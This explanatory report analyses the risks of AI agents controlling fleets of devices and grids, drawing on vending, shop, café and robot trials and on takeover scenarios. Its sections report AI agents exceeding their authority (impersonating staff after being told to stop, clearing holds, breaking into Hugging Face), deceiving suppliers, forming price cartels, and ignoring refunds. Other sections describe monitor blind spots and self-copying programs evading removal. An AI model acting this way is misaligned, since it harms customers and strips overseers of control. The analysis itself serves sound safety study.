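An optimiser gives no weight to anything its engineers left out of its objective. The home battery from the first section holds 12 kilowatt-hours, keeps 3 back in case of a power cut and can supply 3 kilowatts for three hours. If engineers tell a new controller to earn as much as possible from selling power, but leave out the reserve, it will sell 4 kilowatts for three hours and leave the battery empty at the end of the evening. Across 100,000 such batteries, the operator sells an extra 100 megawatts and households lose 300 megawatt-hours of backup.

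Nothing looks wrong that evening, because income has gone up. If a storm cuts the power at midnight, every household discovers the omission at the same time. If one family had set up its own battery badly, it would also be in the dark, but its neighbours might still have power.

Language models can similarly neglect what their score leaves out. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs, an AI safety company, in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and is scored on the money it has at the end. In a version with competing agents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, so the objective alone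 does not determine a model's behavior, but an operator has more control over the objective than over the model's tendencies.

### Conditions unlike those in training

A controller trained on mild winters may have learned that switching heat pumps off for two hours every evening saves money and bothers nobody. If it does the same on the coldest night in decades, it will chill every home in the fleet, because a house loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures. If a home at 20°C cools by 1 degree in two hours when it is 10°C outside, it will cool by about 4 degrees when it is −20°C outside, since the difference is four times as large.

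Cold weather reaches a whole region at once, so the controller would treat every home the same way before it could see a problem in any of them. The pumps would then all restart at full power, creating the risk to the grid described earlier.

Language models in laboratory tests have missed physical facts that their instructions left out. In *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), language models steered a small wheeled robot around an office. Before the researchers told the model that the robot was on wheels, it drove the robot down stairs. Adding that fact to the instructions helped, but the researchers point out that nobody could list every such limit for a more complex machine. On another occasion, the model tried to warn people about some stairs, moved the robot closer to photograph the stairs and drove it off the edge.

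The controller's behaviour can also change while its permissions and code stay the same. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, call this drift and attribute it to model updates, altered prompts and new kinds of input. They cite someone else's simulation of 847 workflows, in which agents' success at their tasks fell by 42%, typically starting to decline after about 73 interactions. An agent that made one dispatch decision a minute would reach that point in about an hour and a quarter. Marín and Chaudhary have not yet tested the remedy they propose on real systems.

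### A misread instruction

Suppose the manager of a delivery company with 100 depots types "don't charge above 20 tonight", meaning that the vans should stop charging if electricity costs more than 20 cents. The agent interprets 20 as a battery percentage. Every charger carries out the agent's command correctly, and in the morning thousands of vans are only 20% charged.

If the message had gone to 100 depot managers instead, each with a 2% chance of misreading it, two would have misread it on average. Some managers would probably also have phoned to ask what "20" meant. A single agent with the same error rate has a 2% chance of getting all 100 depots wrong at once. This is a common-cause failure, and 100 idle depots could stop the company's deliveries for a day.

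Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a mistake of this kind in a shop that the company let its model Claude run. Staff were voting on a name for a second AI agent that would serve as the shop's chief executive. After some prompting from staff, the shop's agent confused naming the chief executive with choosing one and announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job. The organisers easily spotted the mistake because the agent had announced it, and they had to step in. A wrong number in a charging schedule is much harder to notice. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models present correct and incorrect figures with the same confidence and in the same format, so a grid operator cannot tell them apart without redoing the calculation.

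### Exceeding its authority

Suppose a robotaxi company asks an agent to shorten customers' waiting times before midnight. Sixty cars are off the road awaiting a brake inspection. The agent's account can clear maintenance holds, although nobody meant it to do so for this purpose. It clears all sixty holds, and waiting times fall because the cars return to service uninspected. Fleet software makes this worse because it usually lets the user act on a whole group of devices at once, so clearing sixty holds takes no more effort than clearing one.

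An AI agent called Mona overstepped in a similar way at a Stockholm café that Andon Labs had put it in charge of. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing office under an employee's name because it reasoned that officials would answer a person faster. After staff told it to stop, it did the same under another employee's name. When the agent in Anthropic's shop heard of thefts, it offered a member of staff a job as security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone, and backed down when a colleague said so.

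These agents overstepped while trying to complete their tasks, and they showed little sign of resisting control. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven real vending machines, found no agent that refused maintenance or a shutdown. Two agents worked for months under a third that acted as chief executive, and neither tried to bypass its decisions. However, these were 2025 models, and they had little to gain by resisting in this setting.

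Checking an agent's permissions would not stop most of the failures in these examples, because the controllers were allowed to empty the batteries, switch off the heat pumps and cap the vans' charge. Marín and Chaudhary argue more generally that an agent can become unsafe while remaining fully authorised, partly because a series of harmless actions can add up to a harmful one. For example, twenty commands that each discharge a battery by 5% can empty it.

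### How many devices a bad command reaches

In all four cases, the damage depends on how quickly the controller works through the fleet and how soon somebody stops it. If each command goes to one device, an upper limit is

devices affected = commands per minute × minutes until detection and halt

up to the size of the fleet. Suppose a company has 50,000 car chargers and its controller sends out a wrong setting at 2,000 commands a minute. The fault takes ten minutes to show in the first charger's readings, staff need two more to notice it, and halting the controller takes three. By then 2,000 × 15 = 30,000 chargers have the wrong setting. If staff noticed and halted it instantly, the number would still be 20,000, because the controller would have been sending commands for ten minutes before there was anything to notice.

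If the fault took 25 minutes or more to show, the whole fleet would have the setting before the first charger showed it. Sending commands more slowly would help in that case, though better monitoring would not. At 100 commands a minute, the same fifteen minutes would expose 1,500 chargers. If the controller broadcasts one message to every device, the entire fleet is exposed from the start.

A large fleet can also reveal rare faults sooner. If a setting harms one charger in a thousand, a single household might never see the problem, but an operator sending that setting out in 2,000 commands a minute would damage about two chargers a minute. The operator will notice only if it measures what the fault affects. An operator that monitored only income would have seen nothing wrong with the batteries that sold their reserve. Halting the controller also does not reverse harm it has already done,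 such as draining batteries.

Detection may be slow even when the fleet is small. With only seven vending machines, Andon Labs could read nearly every customer conversation, but it could not keep up with everything else the agents wrote, including their reasoning and their messages to one another. It therefore used other language models to watch for clear misbehaviour. To save money, the company gave these models only a short stretch of messages at a time, so they often could not verify whether an agent was telling the truth. It relied on later reviews of the full history to catch what they missed. That delay is acceptable for a vending machine, but a harmful command from a controller that reaches a whole fleet in 25 minutes would have reached every device long before such a review.

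### What happened when language models ran real shops

Anthropic and Andon Labs opened a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in early 2025. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices, looked for suppliers and answered customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. According to Anthropic, the agent sold metal cubes below cost, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When an employee questioned its discounts, it announced a plan to end them but was offering them again within days. Operators therefore cannot assume that a correction made in conversation will last.

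Andon Labs' seven machines used six different models and took more than $14,000 in sales from over 500 people, but none made a meaningful profit, even with regular human help. One agent agreed to sell $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit, a loss of $49,000 on paper. Many of the customers worked at AI companies and enjoyed trying to trick the agents, so these results do not show how often an agent goes wrong when everyone cooperates. Some failures needed no trickery. In Stockholm, the agent Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that it then suggested using the high-speed oven, until staff explained that the eggs would probably explode.

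The San Francisco shop did much better in its second phase, with almost no loss-making weeks. The agent now used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, but it also had better tools and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Because these changes all came in the same period, it is unknown how much the newer models contributed to the improvement. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes.

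The AI chief executive helped much less. Its job was to impose discipline, yet it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributes this to both agents running on the same model and sharing its blind spots, which supports the earlier point that a second copy of a model is a poor check on the first. By June 2026, Andon Labs was running whole shops and cafés with a lead agent directing others that handled purchasing, customers and deliveries, although people still did the physical work (Fortune, 2026).

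### Tests on robots and power grids

*Butter-Bench* comes closer to direct control of a machine. Six models attempted each of six parts of an office delivery five times. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40% of its attempts, while three people using the same controls averaged 95%. No model detected when the recipient had moved from the place marked on the map. When the task was to wait until the recipient had taken the butter, the models succeeded 10% of the time and the people 67%. Grok 4 once drove back to its charger six seconds after announcing its arrival. A Google model trained for robots scored 27%, worse than Google's general model. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

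For power grids, Rojas and colleagues compared a language model that does its own calculations with one that passes them to conventional software. Both scheduled electric car charging using data from real charging stations. The model working alone left between 7.5 and 9.5 times as much of the drivers' demand unmet, while the version with a conventional optimiser matched the best possible schedule. In a harder test, an agent had to repair simulated grids that had broken their operating limits after a component failed. It reduced the total number of violations by 52.3% but fully repaired only 17 of 39 cases (44%), leaving the rest outside their limits.

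Results also depend heavily on which model is used. *From Detection to Action* (2026) tested agents that respond to faults in an industrial mixing module. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs without correction. But in one sensor-fault case, only 64.6% of plans were correct because a model kept choosing a bypass when the normal route still worked. Prompting it again fixed only a third of the runs that needed correction. *Grid-Agent* (2025) also found large differences between models in a simulated grid. The small model GPT-4.1-nano hardly ever chose to cut customers' demand, which may explain why it did worse where such cuts were essential. An operator that switches its controller to a cheaper model cannot assume that its old test results still apply.

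#### Do newer models behave better?

Newer models are generally more capable, but they have not behaved steadily better in Andon Labs' simulations. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in May that Claude Opus 4.8 formed price cartels less often than its predecessors and largely avoided their deceptive tactics, but also earned less. A later model, Claude Fable 5, used deception again. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it told a supplier about a cheaper offer that did not exist, and in the company's other business simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

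Claude Opus 5, tested later, broke 11 truces with its competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for the Chinese model Kimi K3. It recognised that fixing prices could violate American competition law but later proposed similar arrangements anyway. Reports differ on which model earned the most. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5 the highest average balance, $11,182, while TechRepublic names GPT-5.6 Sol as the winner. Andon Labs thinks a good human strategy could make about $63,000, but that estimate is for the version without competitors and is not directly comparable with Opus 5's balance. A fleet operator cannot infer from a model's higher earnings that it will respect limits nobody spelled out.

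### When several AI systems interact

Harm can also arise between AI systems that each do what their owners want. In their study of interacting AI, Darius and colleagues examine an imagined electricity network with AI agents at every level. Some manage single homes, others combine many homes into a "virtual power plant" that sells their power together, and others help run the national grid. Human operators do much of the work of running the grid today.

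In the study's first scenario, herding, a favourable weather forecast leads several trading programs to buy electricity, and the price rises slightly. Other programs follow the trend. Trade publications report the rise, and programs that scan the news respond to the reports by buying. The price then has little to do with how much electricity is available, and it collapses when a power station fails or the weather changes. The study is mainly about the market, but a fleet of batteries that follows the price would also charge or discharge at the wrong times, adding to the problem of controllers that switch together by accident.

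In the second scenario, competing programs learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. One raises its price a little, and a rival learns that matching the rise earns more than undercutting it. The rise proves profitable for the first program, so it tries another. This is easier if several companies buy their pricing software from the same supplier. Darius and colleagues cite a simulation in which competing car-charging companies scored between 0.14 and 0.45 on an index of such behaviour, and interpret this as moderate collusion. The cartels in Andon Labs' tests make this scenario more plausible for language models, though those markets were simulated too.

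A mixture of different programs could be harder to predict. Some would follow trends, some would bet against them, and some might make small purchases to fake a trend and profit from the programs that follow it. Darius and colleagues expect this mixture to produce repeated bubbles whose timing nobody could forecast, even though programs that bet against trends should calm the market. These are scenarios, and Darius and colleagues report no case of AI agents destabilising a real grid. Their evidence from real markets includes herding during oil price swings and a lawsuit alleging that shared software raised American rents, neither of which involved fleets of devices.

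In the small shop trials, AI agents made each other worse. Anthropic's shop agent and its chief executive agent sometimes spent the night exchanging increasingly rapturous messages about "eternal transcendence". Andon Labs found that its agents' language became more extreme over time as they talked to themselves and one another. When staff were slow to handle some refunds, one chief executive agent filled its notes with talk of a "nuclear" payment crisis. In the worst cases, the agents stopped using their tools efficiently. An AI controlling a fleet of devices could similarly perform worst during an emergency.

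Software agents have also coordinated without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Investigations by OpenAI and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that large numbers of agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages and taken part in the break-in together. The incident does not show that they could control physical devices.

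Stopping such behaviour is simplest when one organisation runs all the agents, because it can halt them together. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, contrasts this with agents from several organisations that share a set of rules, and with agents that meet on the open internet under no common authority. In those settings, interactions between agents can cause a failure that no single organisation's controls can reach. If five companies' battery controllers began to drive one another's behaviour, each company might find its own controller working normally, and halting one would leave the other four running. The companies would also have to agree that they had a problem, which would add to the time needed to detect and halt it.

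## Whether a fleet failure could become a catastrophe

None of the fleet failures described so far is known to have killed anyone. They trapped passengers, delayed an ambulance, exposed the inside of strangers' homes and ruined equipment at wind farms. A catastrophe would be far larger. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) uses the legal scholar Richard Posner's definition of a catastrophic risk, an event of low or unknown probability that would inflict enormous losses. Posner put the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, which killed more than 200,000 people, near the bottom of his scale. It is hard to see how any fleet now in service could cause harm on that scale, so a more useful threshold is hundreds of deaths, or the loss of an essential service across a large region for days.

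A fleet failure could become a catastrophe only if five conditions were met. A person or an AI system would need access to many devices. Those devices would have to be capable of serious harm, act together, and keep going while people tried to stop them. Recovery would also have to be slow. Known incidents have met some of these conditions, but none has met all five.

### Testing the five conditions

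Access is the best documented, as the DJI and Mirai cases show. Differences in hardware may limit how many devices one attacker can reach. The flaw in DJI's servers gave no access to other companies' vacuums, and an attacker who wanted to control most of the household devices in a country might have to break into dozens of firms. But different products can share a supplier. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed computers of many brands because they all ran the same security program. Nobody has published a count of how many device fleets depend on the same cloud company or software component, so it is unclear how much protection the variety gives.

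Devices differ in how much harm they can do. A 4-kilogram robot vacuum moving at 0.3 metres a second has less than a fifth of a joule of kinetic energy. A two-tonne car at 50 kilometres an hour has about 190,000 joules, roughly a million times as much. Even one heavy vehicle can cause mass casualties, as happened in Nice in 2016 when a man drove a lorry into a crowd and killed 86 people.

Using robotaxis this way would be much harder than stopping them. In Wuhan, at least 100 cars stopped, apparently without anyone intending it. Waymo's remote assistants give advice that a car can reject, so an intruder with an assistant's account could not simply steer cars at people. The intruder would probably have to replace the driving software on each car by getting a malicious update past the company's checks.

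Simple actions are easy to coordinate. A fleet controller exists to make many devices act together, and devices from different companies could all switch on at six o'clock because each has a clock. The intruders in Poland acted at many sites in one day, apparently without AI. Complicated plans are harder to coordinate. Moving cars, drones and robots through a city so that each arrives where the others need it would take constant adjustment, and the language models tested on a single office robot did badly at far simpler tasks.

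Attacks through physical devices are also hard to sustain. A hijacked electric car needs charging, a drone can fly for perhaps half an hour, and the owner of a home battery can usually switch it off. Restarting a device infected with Mirai removed the malware, although another infected device could soon reinfect it. A stopped car, however, can keep blocking a road without power. Intruders can also lock the operator out, as they tried to do in Poland by changing passwords.

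The number of deaths may depend mostly on how long recovery takes. Two blackouts suggest this, though neither involved an attack or AI. In April 2025 a blackout cut power to most of Spain and Portugal, but nearly everyone had it back by the next morning, and reports linked only a handful of deaths to the outage. In February 2021 a winter storm disabled power stations and gas supplies in Texas, and millions of homes lost power, many for days. The state counted 246 deaths, most from the cold.

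The grid simulations suggest that load shedding would contain most attacks through household devices, though it would cut off many customers for a while. To cause anything like the Texas disaster, an attacker would have to damage equipment or repeat the attack whenever operators restored the supply. The attacker could repeat it only while still in control of the devices, and repairs could take weeks if each device needed a visit. For example, 500 technicians who each repaired eight devices a day would take 25 days to repair 100,000 disabled devices.

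### How many stopped cars would block Manhattan

*Cyberphysical Risks of Hacked Internet-Connected Vehicles* (2019), by the physicists Skanda Vivek, David Yanni and colleagues, examines what would happen if hackers disabled many cars at once. They simulated traffic on a multi-lane road, then applied the results to a map of Manhattan's streets using percolation theory, which describes how a network loses its through routes as its links close at random.

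A simplified version shows why the effect comes on suddenly. Suppose disabled cars fill a share *q* of the car-length spaces on a three-lane street. Traffic cannot pass a point where all three lanes hold a disabled car, and the chance of this at any one point is *q*³. On a stretch 20 car lengths long, the chance of at least one such barrier is

1 − (1 − *q*³)<sup>20</sup>

This is about 2% if *q* is 0.1 and about 15% if *q* is 0.2, so twice as many disabled cars block more than seven times as many streets. The blocked streets then break up the network. On a large, perfectly regular grid, routes across town disappear once random closures block half of the stretches between junctions.

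Vivek and colleagues found that if 20% of the cars in Manhattan were disabled at rush hour, drivers could move around a few blocks but could not cross town. Disabling 10% would be enough to keep emergency vehicles from getting through quickly.

These percentages refer to all cars on the road, including those with human drivers. If 100,000 vehicles were on Manhattan's streets at rush hour (an invented figure), 10% would be 10,000, more than twice Waymo's entire fleet in November 2026. No robotaxi company could block Manhattan this way today, though a flaw in a popular make of ordinary connected car might. The cars in this model also stop at random places, and an attacker who chose to stop them at bridges and tunnels would need fewer cars.

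Blocking a city's roads would cause deaths mainly by delaying treatment. *Delays in Emergency Care and Mortality during Major U.S. Marathons* (Jena et al., 2017) studied older patients with heart attacks or cardiac arrest in 11 American cities. Within 30 days, 28.2% of those admitted on the day of a marathon had died, compared with 24.9% of those admitted on nearby days. Ambulance journeys took about four minutes longer on race days. In a city with 30 such emergencies a day, the difference in mortality would mean about one extra death. A sudden citywide jam would be worse than a marathon, which hospitals can plan for, and would also delay fire engines. Even so, a one-day blockage seems more likely to cause tens of deaths than thousands, unless it coincided with another disaster.

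### Arguments that the danger could grow

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) sorts possible disasters by how powerful the AI is. It places hijacked devices at an early stage, before any AI can improve itself. Its scenario is a computer virus with limited AI that adapts to many kinds of hardware and tricks people into installing it. The danger depends on the number of devices and the power of each, so a few nuclear weapon systems could be as dangerous as a vast number of weaker machines. Turchin and Denkenberger consider human extinction possible only in an extreme case, with billions of sophisticated, largely autonomous robots.

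Such a classification shows what could happen but not how likely it is. An adaptive virus would, however, weaken the objection that hardware varies from product to product. Writing a separate attack for each product used to take a specialist's time, but AI agents have since carried out ten kinds of attack on a practice device with little difficulty.

RAND's warning that a single update or hack could turn many robots against people depends on the robots working with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about when it might arrive. In their most detailed scenario, robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the highways and driverless locomotives block the railway. The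 attack endangers a million people who live or work nearby and disrupts a third of the country's container shipping.

Today's fleets cannot obtain explosives or load them, so somebody would have to do this large part of the work in such an attack. The scenario would become more plausible if robots that could handle unfamiliar objects were common. Vermeer and colleagues accept that a hacked robot vacuum could do much less harm than a hacked humanoid robot. They think existing security practice could contain most of the risk, but this assumes that companies apply it properly, which the owners of the Polish wind and solar farms did not.

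#### Programs that copy themselves

Dubber and Lazar agree that physical machines are limited. A rogue autonomous weapon runs out of fuel, ammunition or spare parts, so they compare it to an industrial accident. They see more danger in "military AI cyber agents", software that has none of these needs and would plan and carry out attacks on computer networks without human help. They expect governments to build such agents to threaten power, water and fuel supplies, and to deploy them before testing them properly because rivals might deploy theirs first. An agent that escaped control could copy itself around the world, and defenders would have to find every copy.

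Whether such a program would survive depends on how fast it spreads and how fast people remove it. If defenders delete 90% of the copies each day and each survivor then makes *k* new ones, the number of copies is multiplied each day by 0.1 × (1 + *k*). The program dies out if *k* is 5 (a factor of 0.6) and spreads if *k* is 12 (a factor of 1.3). A program that hides well can copy itself far more slowly and still survive. If defenders find only 10% of the copies each day, one new copy for every nine survivors is enough to keep the number steady.

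One objection is that AI agents are too fragile for this. Dubber and Lazar reply that computers exchange data in standard, clearly labelled formats, which are easier to interpret than a street. Two much simpler programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 without adapting. Another objection is that copying large AI models would create noticeable traffic. Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies before anyone noticed, but they concede that running one model across many scattered computers would be slow and difficult.

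Their reply about fragility does not apply to the devices themselves. An agent that is good at breaking into a fleet's server could still be clumsy at steering the fleet's robots, although shutting them all down would take little skill. The 2017 attacks also show that huge financial losses can occur without mass casualties.

When Dubber and Lazar wrote in 2025, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. By their account, AI tools could handle most stages of an attack but were still weakest at choosing and carrying out the final action. OpenAI's agents have since gone further. International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that in the July break-in they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Because these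 agents came from one company's internal tests, they are much easier to halt than copies scattered across strangers' computers.

#### Amodei's warning

That incident prompted the most specific warning so far. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable swarm with similar behaviour might do far more damage. According to International Business Times UK, he thought that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with ..." and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. In an essay in June, he had warned that the newest models could disrupt critical infrastructure and the financial system.

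The period Amodei named runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to judge his forecast, which concerns what a swarm could do, not whether one will. Security experts doubt that anyone could take over the whole internet, because its infrastructure is fragmented and such a botnet would need so many resources. But Mirai's 600,000 devices, equal to about 0.003% of the roughly 20 billion now connected, were enough for the attack on Dyn that cut off major websites. A botnet could therefore do great damage without coming close to what Amodei describes.

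His warning is about the internet and money, so it applies to device fleets only indirectly. A persistent botnet could give an attacker lasting access to many devices and a way to coordinate them. But it would not make a robot vacuum more dangerous or remove the protections on a power grid.

#### Whether the conditions are independent

Part of the disagreement is about how to combine the probabilities of the five conditions. Suppose each has a 20% chance of holding in a given attack. If they are independent, all five hold with probability 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or in about one attack in 3,100. If they share a single cause, so that whenever one holds the others do too, all five hold in one attack in five.

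The figures are invented, but they show why sceptics and worried researchers can draw very different conclusions from the same incidents. Sceptics tend to treat each condition as a separate obstacle. Those who fear advanced AI expect the same system to find the flaws, coordinate the devices and resist removal, which would make the conditions more likely to be met together. For today's fleets, limits on range, power and physical ability do not depend on how clever the attacker is, so it is probably more accurate to treat those conditions as independent. Independence is a poor assumption for access, coordination and persistence.

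### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

Over two months from spring 2025, RAND ran four two-hour exercises to see how American officials might respond to such an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Participants played senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the US president. RAND did not intend the exercises as a forecast, and the researchers deliberately chose a scenario in which people lose control of AI.

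The scenario began with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and there were similar attacks abroad. The participants did not know who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents had acted on their own, had spread around the world and were taking over factories. The agents' motives were unknown.

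Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four sessions, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. Eleven of the officials were in the same session, so the other three groups were mostly analysts. The results are therefore better evidence of how people who study these problems reason than of how a government would act.

#### Who did it

The participants' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would need China's help at once to lock down networks. Mobilising against China while working closely with it would be very difficult, so a wrong guess in the first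 days could rule out the right response.

The participants wanted to take some steps that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and having plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

#### What could they switch off

All four groups wanted to shut down the devices most at risk and leave the rest running, but they did not think the government could do this. Officials would need to know which devices were in use and where, and would need cooperation from the companies that made and ran them, some of which were foreign. Some participants thought the shut-off switches would have to be physical parts of the devices, since an attacker who controlled the software could ignore a remote command. Participants in two sessions raised concerns about the security of such switches and about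 civil rights.

The participants judged that this gap exists, but RAND did not test any real shutdown. Their judgement is plausible because a shutdown can also do harm. Stopping every driverless car at once would repeat the Wuhan outage on a national scale. The groups that discussed the public's role disagreed about whether civilians should destroy suspect machines. Some thought the emergency might justify it, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

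The first attack in the scenario took place in late 2025 or early 2026, and nothing like it happened in that period. This is weak evidence about the risk, because an exercise shows how people make decisions once an event has happened, and the designers simply assumed that the AI could gain control of so many systems.

### The outages of November 2026

Uncertainty about who or what is to blame for a failure is a problem even when there has been no attack. In November 2026, a series of technical failures hit the United States within about a week. Microsoft's email service failed on Thursday 12 November, and a communications failure grounded flights nationwide the next day. Customers of several large banks reported trouble the following Monday. The Los Angeles Times' *'It's not fine'* (2026) reports that major outages on Tuesday affected Apple, the hotel company Marriott and a highly classified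 network at the National Security Agency.

On the Monday evening, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested on Fox News that AI might be responsible. He was passing on a theory from a technology expert he would not name that AI programs able to write and repair their own code could be overwhelming older systems. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) notes that Mullin offered no technical evidence. He also said that he was 98% certain the failures were not cyberattacks, and that CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, considered them unrelated. CISA had not said that AI caused them.

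The companies and agencies involved gave ordinary explanations. Microsoft blamed its outage on a shortage of network capacity and told reporters it had nothing to do with AI agents, according to International Business Times UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026). JPMorgan Chase reported a software bug. The flight failure began with a router, a device that directs network traffic.

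According to Reuters' account in The Straits Times, *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding*, the contractor L3Harris had installed a new router at a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) radio site in Arkansas. The FAA's network then received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which disrupted radar and aircraft communications at 17 of the 22 centres that manage traffic between airports. Flights stopped for nearly five hours, and airlines cancelled more than 18,000. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* gives the FAA's count for that day as about 12,500, including some cancellations with other causes. The higher figure probably includes the disruption over the weekend.

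On 30 November L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. The company also said that the recent replacement of a copper line with fibre had made the problem worse (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). The Associated Press also reported the incompatibility (Scripps News, *Contractor reveals what triggered nationwide FAA ground stop*, 2026). L3Harris has an interest in an explanation that spreads the blame. The owner of the company that made the new routers had earlier said they were working as configured. A person familiar with the inquiry told The Washington Post that investigators had reached no final conclusion (EconoTimes, *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop*, 2026).

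AI may have played an indirect part in some of the other failures. Senator Mark Warner argued that AI now finds security flaws so quickly that companies must rush to repair many systems at once, which strains them. International Business Times' *Cyber Experts Mostly Blame Interconnected Systems and AI 'Patching' For Outages* (2026) reports similar views among security experts. This explanation is more plausible than Mullin's theory, but nobody has publicly traced a particular outage to a rushed repair, and the FAA's trouble began with the replacement of old equipment.

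#### Coincidence or common cause

Experts disagreed about whether so many failures could be unrelated. T.J. Marlin, head of Guardrail Technologies, told the Los Angeles Times that coincidence was statistically improbable and suspected a shared supplier, update or dependency. Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity researcher at Stanford University, thought a common cause was very unlikely but could not rule it out.

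Whether six failures in a week is surprising depends on how often such failures normally happen. If large outages occur at random and average one a week, a week with six or more should come about once in 32 years. If they average two a week, it should come about once in 14 months. There is no agreed count of large outages, partly because people define them differently. Reporters also look harder for new failures after a dramatic one, so a bank problem that would have gone unnoticed in October became national news in November.

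The FAA managed to shut down selected equipment, which participants in RAND's exercises doubted the government could do on a larger scale. L3Harris cut off the Arkansas site and a radar site in Texas, and the network stabilised. But this was one network, run by one cooperative contractor, and no attacker was trying to stay in it.

Finding the cause took much longer. L3Harris published its explanation 17 days after the failure, even though investigators had the routers in a laboratory and the companies were cooperating. AI agents can also be hard to identify. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on 16 July, but only on 21 July did OpenAI announce that its agents were involved. In the RAND scenario, officials had to consider military action before they knew who was responsible, and they got a firm answer within a week.

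## Technical safeguards and their limits

Some safeguards work before anyone knows what has gone wrong. For example, a limit on how fast a fleet can change its power use contains the effects of a software bug, an intruder's command or an AI agent's mistake equally well. Other safeguards stop only one kind of problem. A safeguard can act on new software before its release, on a command, on the device itself, or after a failure.

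### Before new software goes out

In a staged rollout, the operator sends an update to a small part of the fleet, waits, and then sends it to the rest. This works best against faults that appear immediately. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to a few thousand computers first, those would have crashed within minutes, and millions of others would probably have kept running.

Rare faults take longer to show. Suppose an operator has 50,000 devices and an update harms one device in 1,000 each day. If 500 devices receive it first, the chance of seeing any failure on the first day is about 39%. Waiting a week raises it to 97%, but if the update is an urgent security repair, the other 49,500 devices stay exposed for that week. Waiting also may not reveal a fault that occurs only in particular conditions. Waymo's flooding fault could have passed any trial in dry weather.

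Running different software across a fleet limits how many devices one fault can affect. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends versions that use different algorithms or types of sensor. Such versions may still fail together. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, cites a 1986 experiment in which independently written programs failed together more often than they would have if their faults were unrelated. A likely reason is that different programmers find the same parts of a problem hard.

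Varied software also spreads a company's engineers more thinly. Dividing the same effort among several versions can make a system more reliable or less, according to Foo's slide summary of *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Sha thought a simple, reliable core mattered more than the amount of variety.

### On the command

A signed command carries a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so a device can reject forgeries. Many devices lack even this protection. Myrén and colleagues note that the older protocols linking batteries and cars to their control systems often have no encryption or authentication. Zografopoulos and colleagues suggest tying a device's identity to its hardware, for instance to physical characteristics of its battery that are hard to copy.

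A signature proves where a command came from, but not that the command is sensible. A validly signed command can come from an intruder inside the signing service, an optimiser that empties every household's reserve, or an AI assistant following instructions hidden in a calendar invitation.

Rate limits give staff time to notice a mistake, but they also slow the correction. At 100 commands a minute, correcting 50,000 chargers takes more than eight hours. The operator could exempt repairs from the limit, though an intruder might then disguise a harmful command as a repair.

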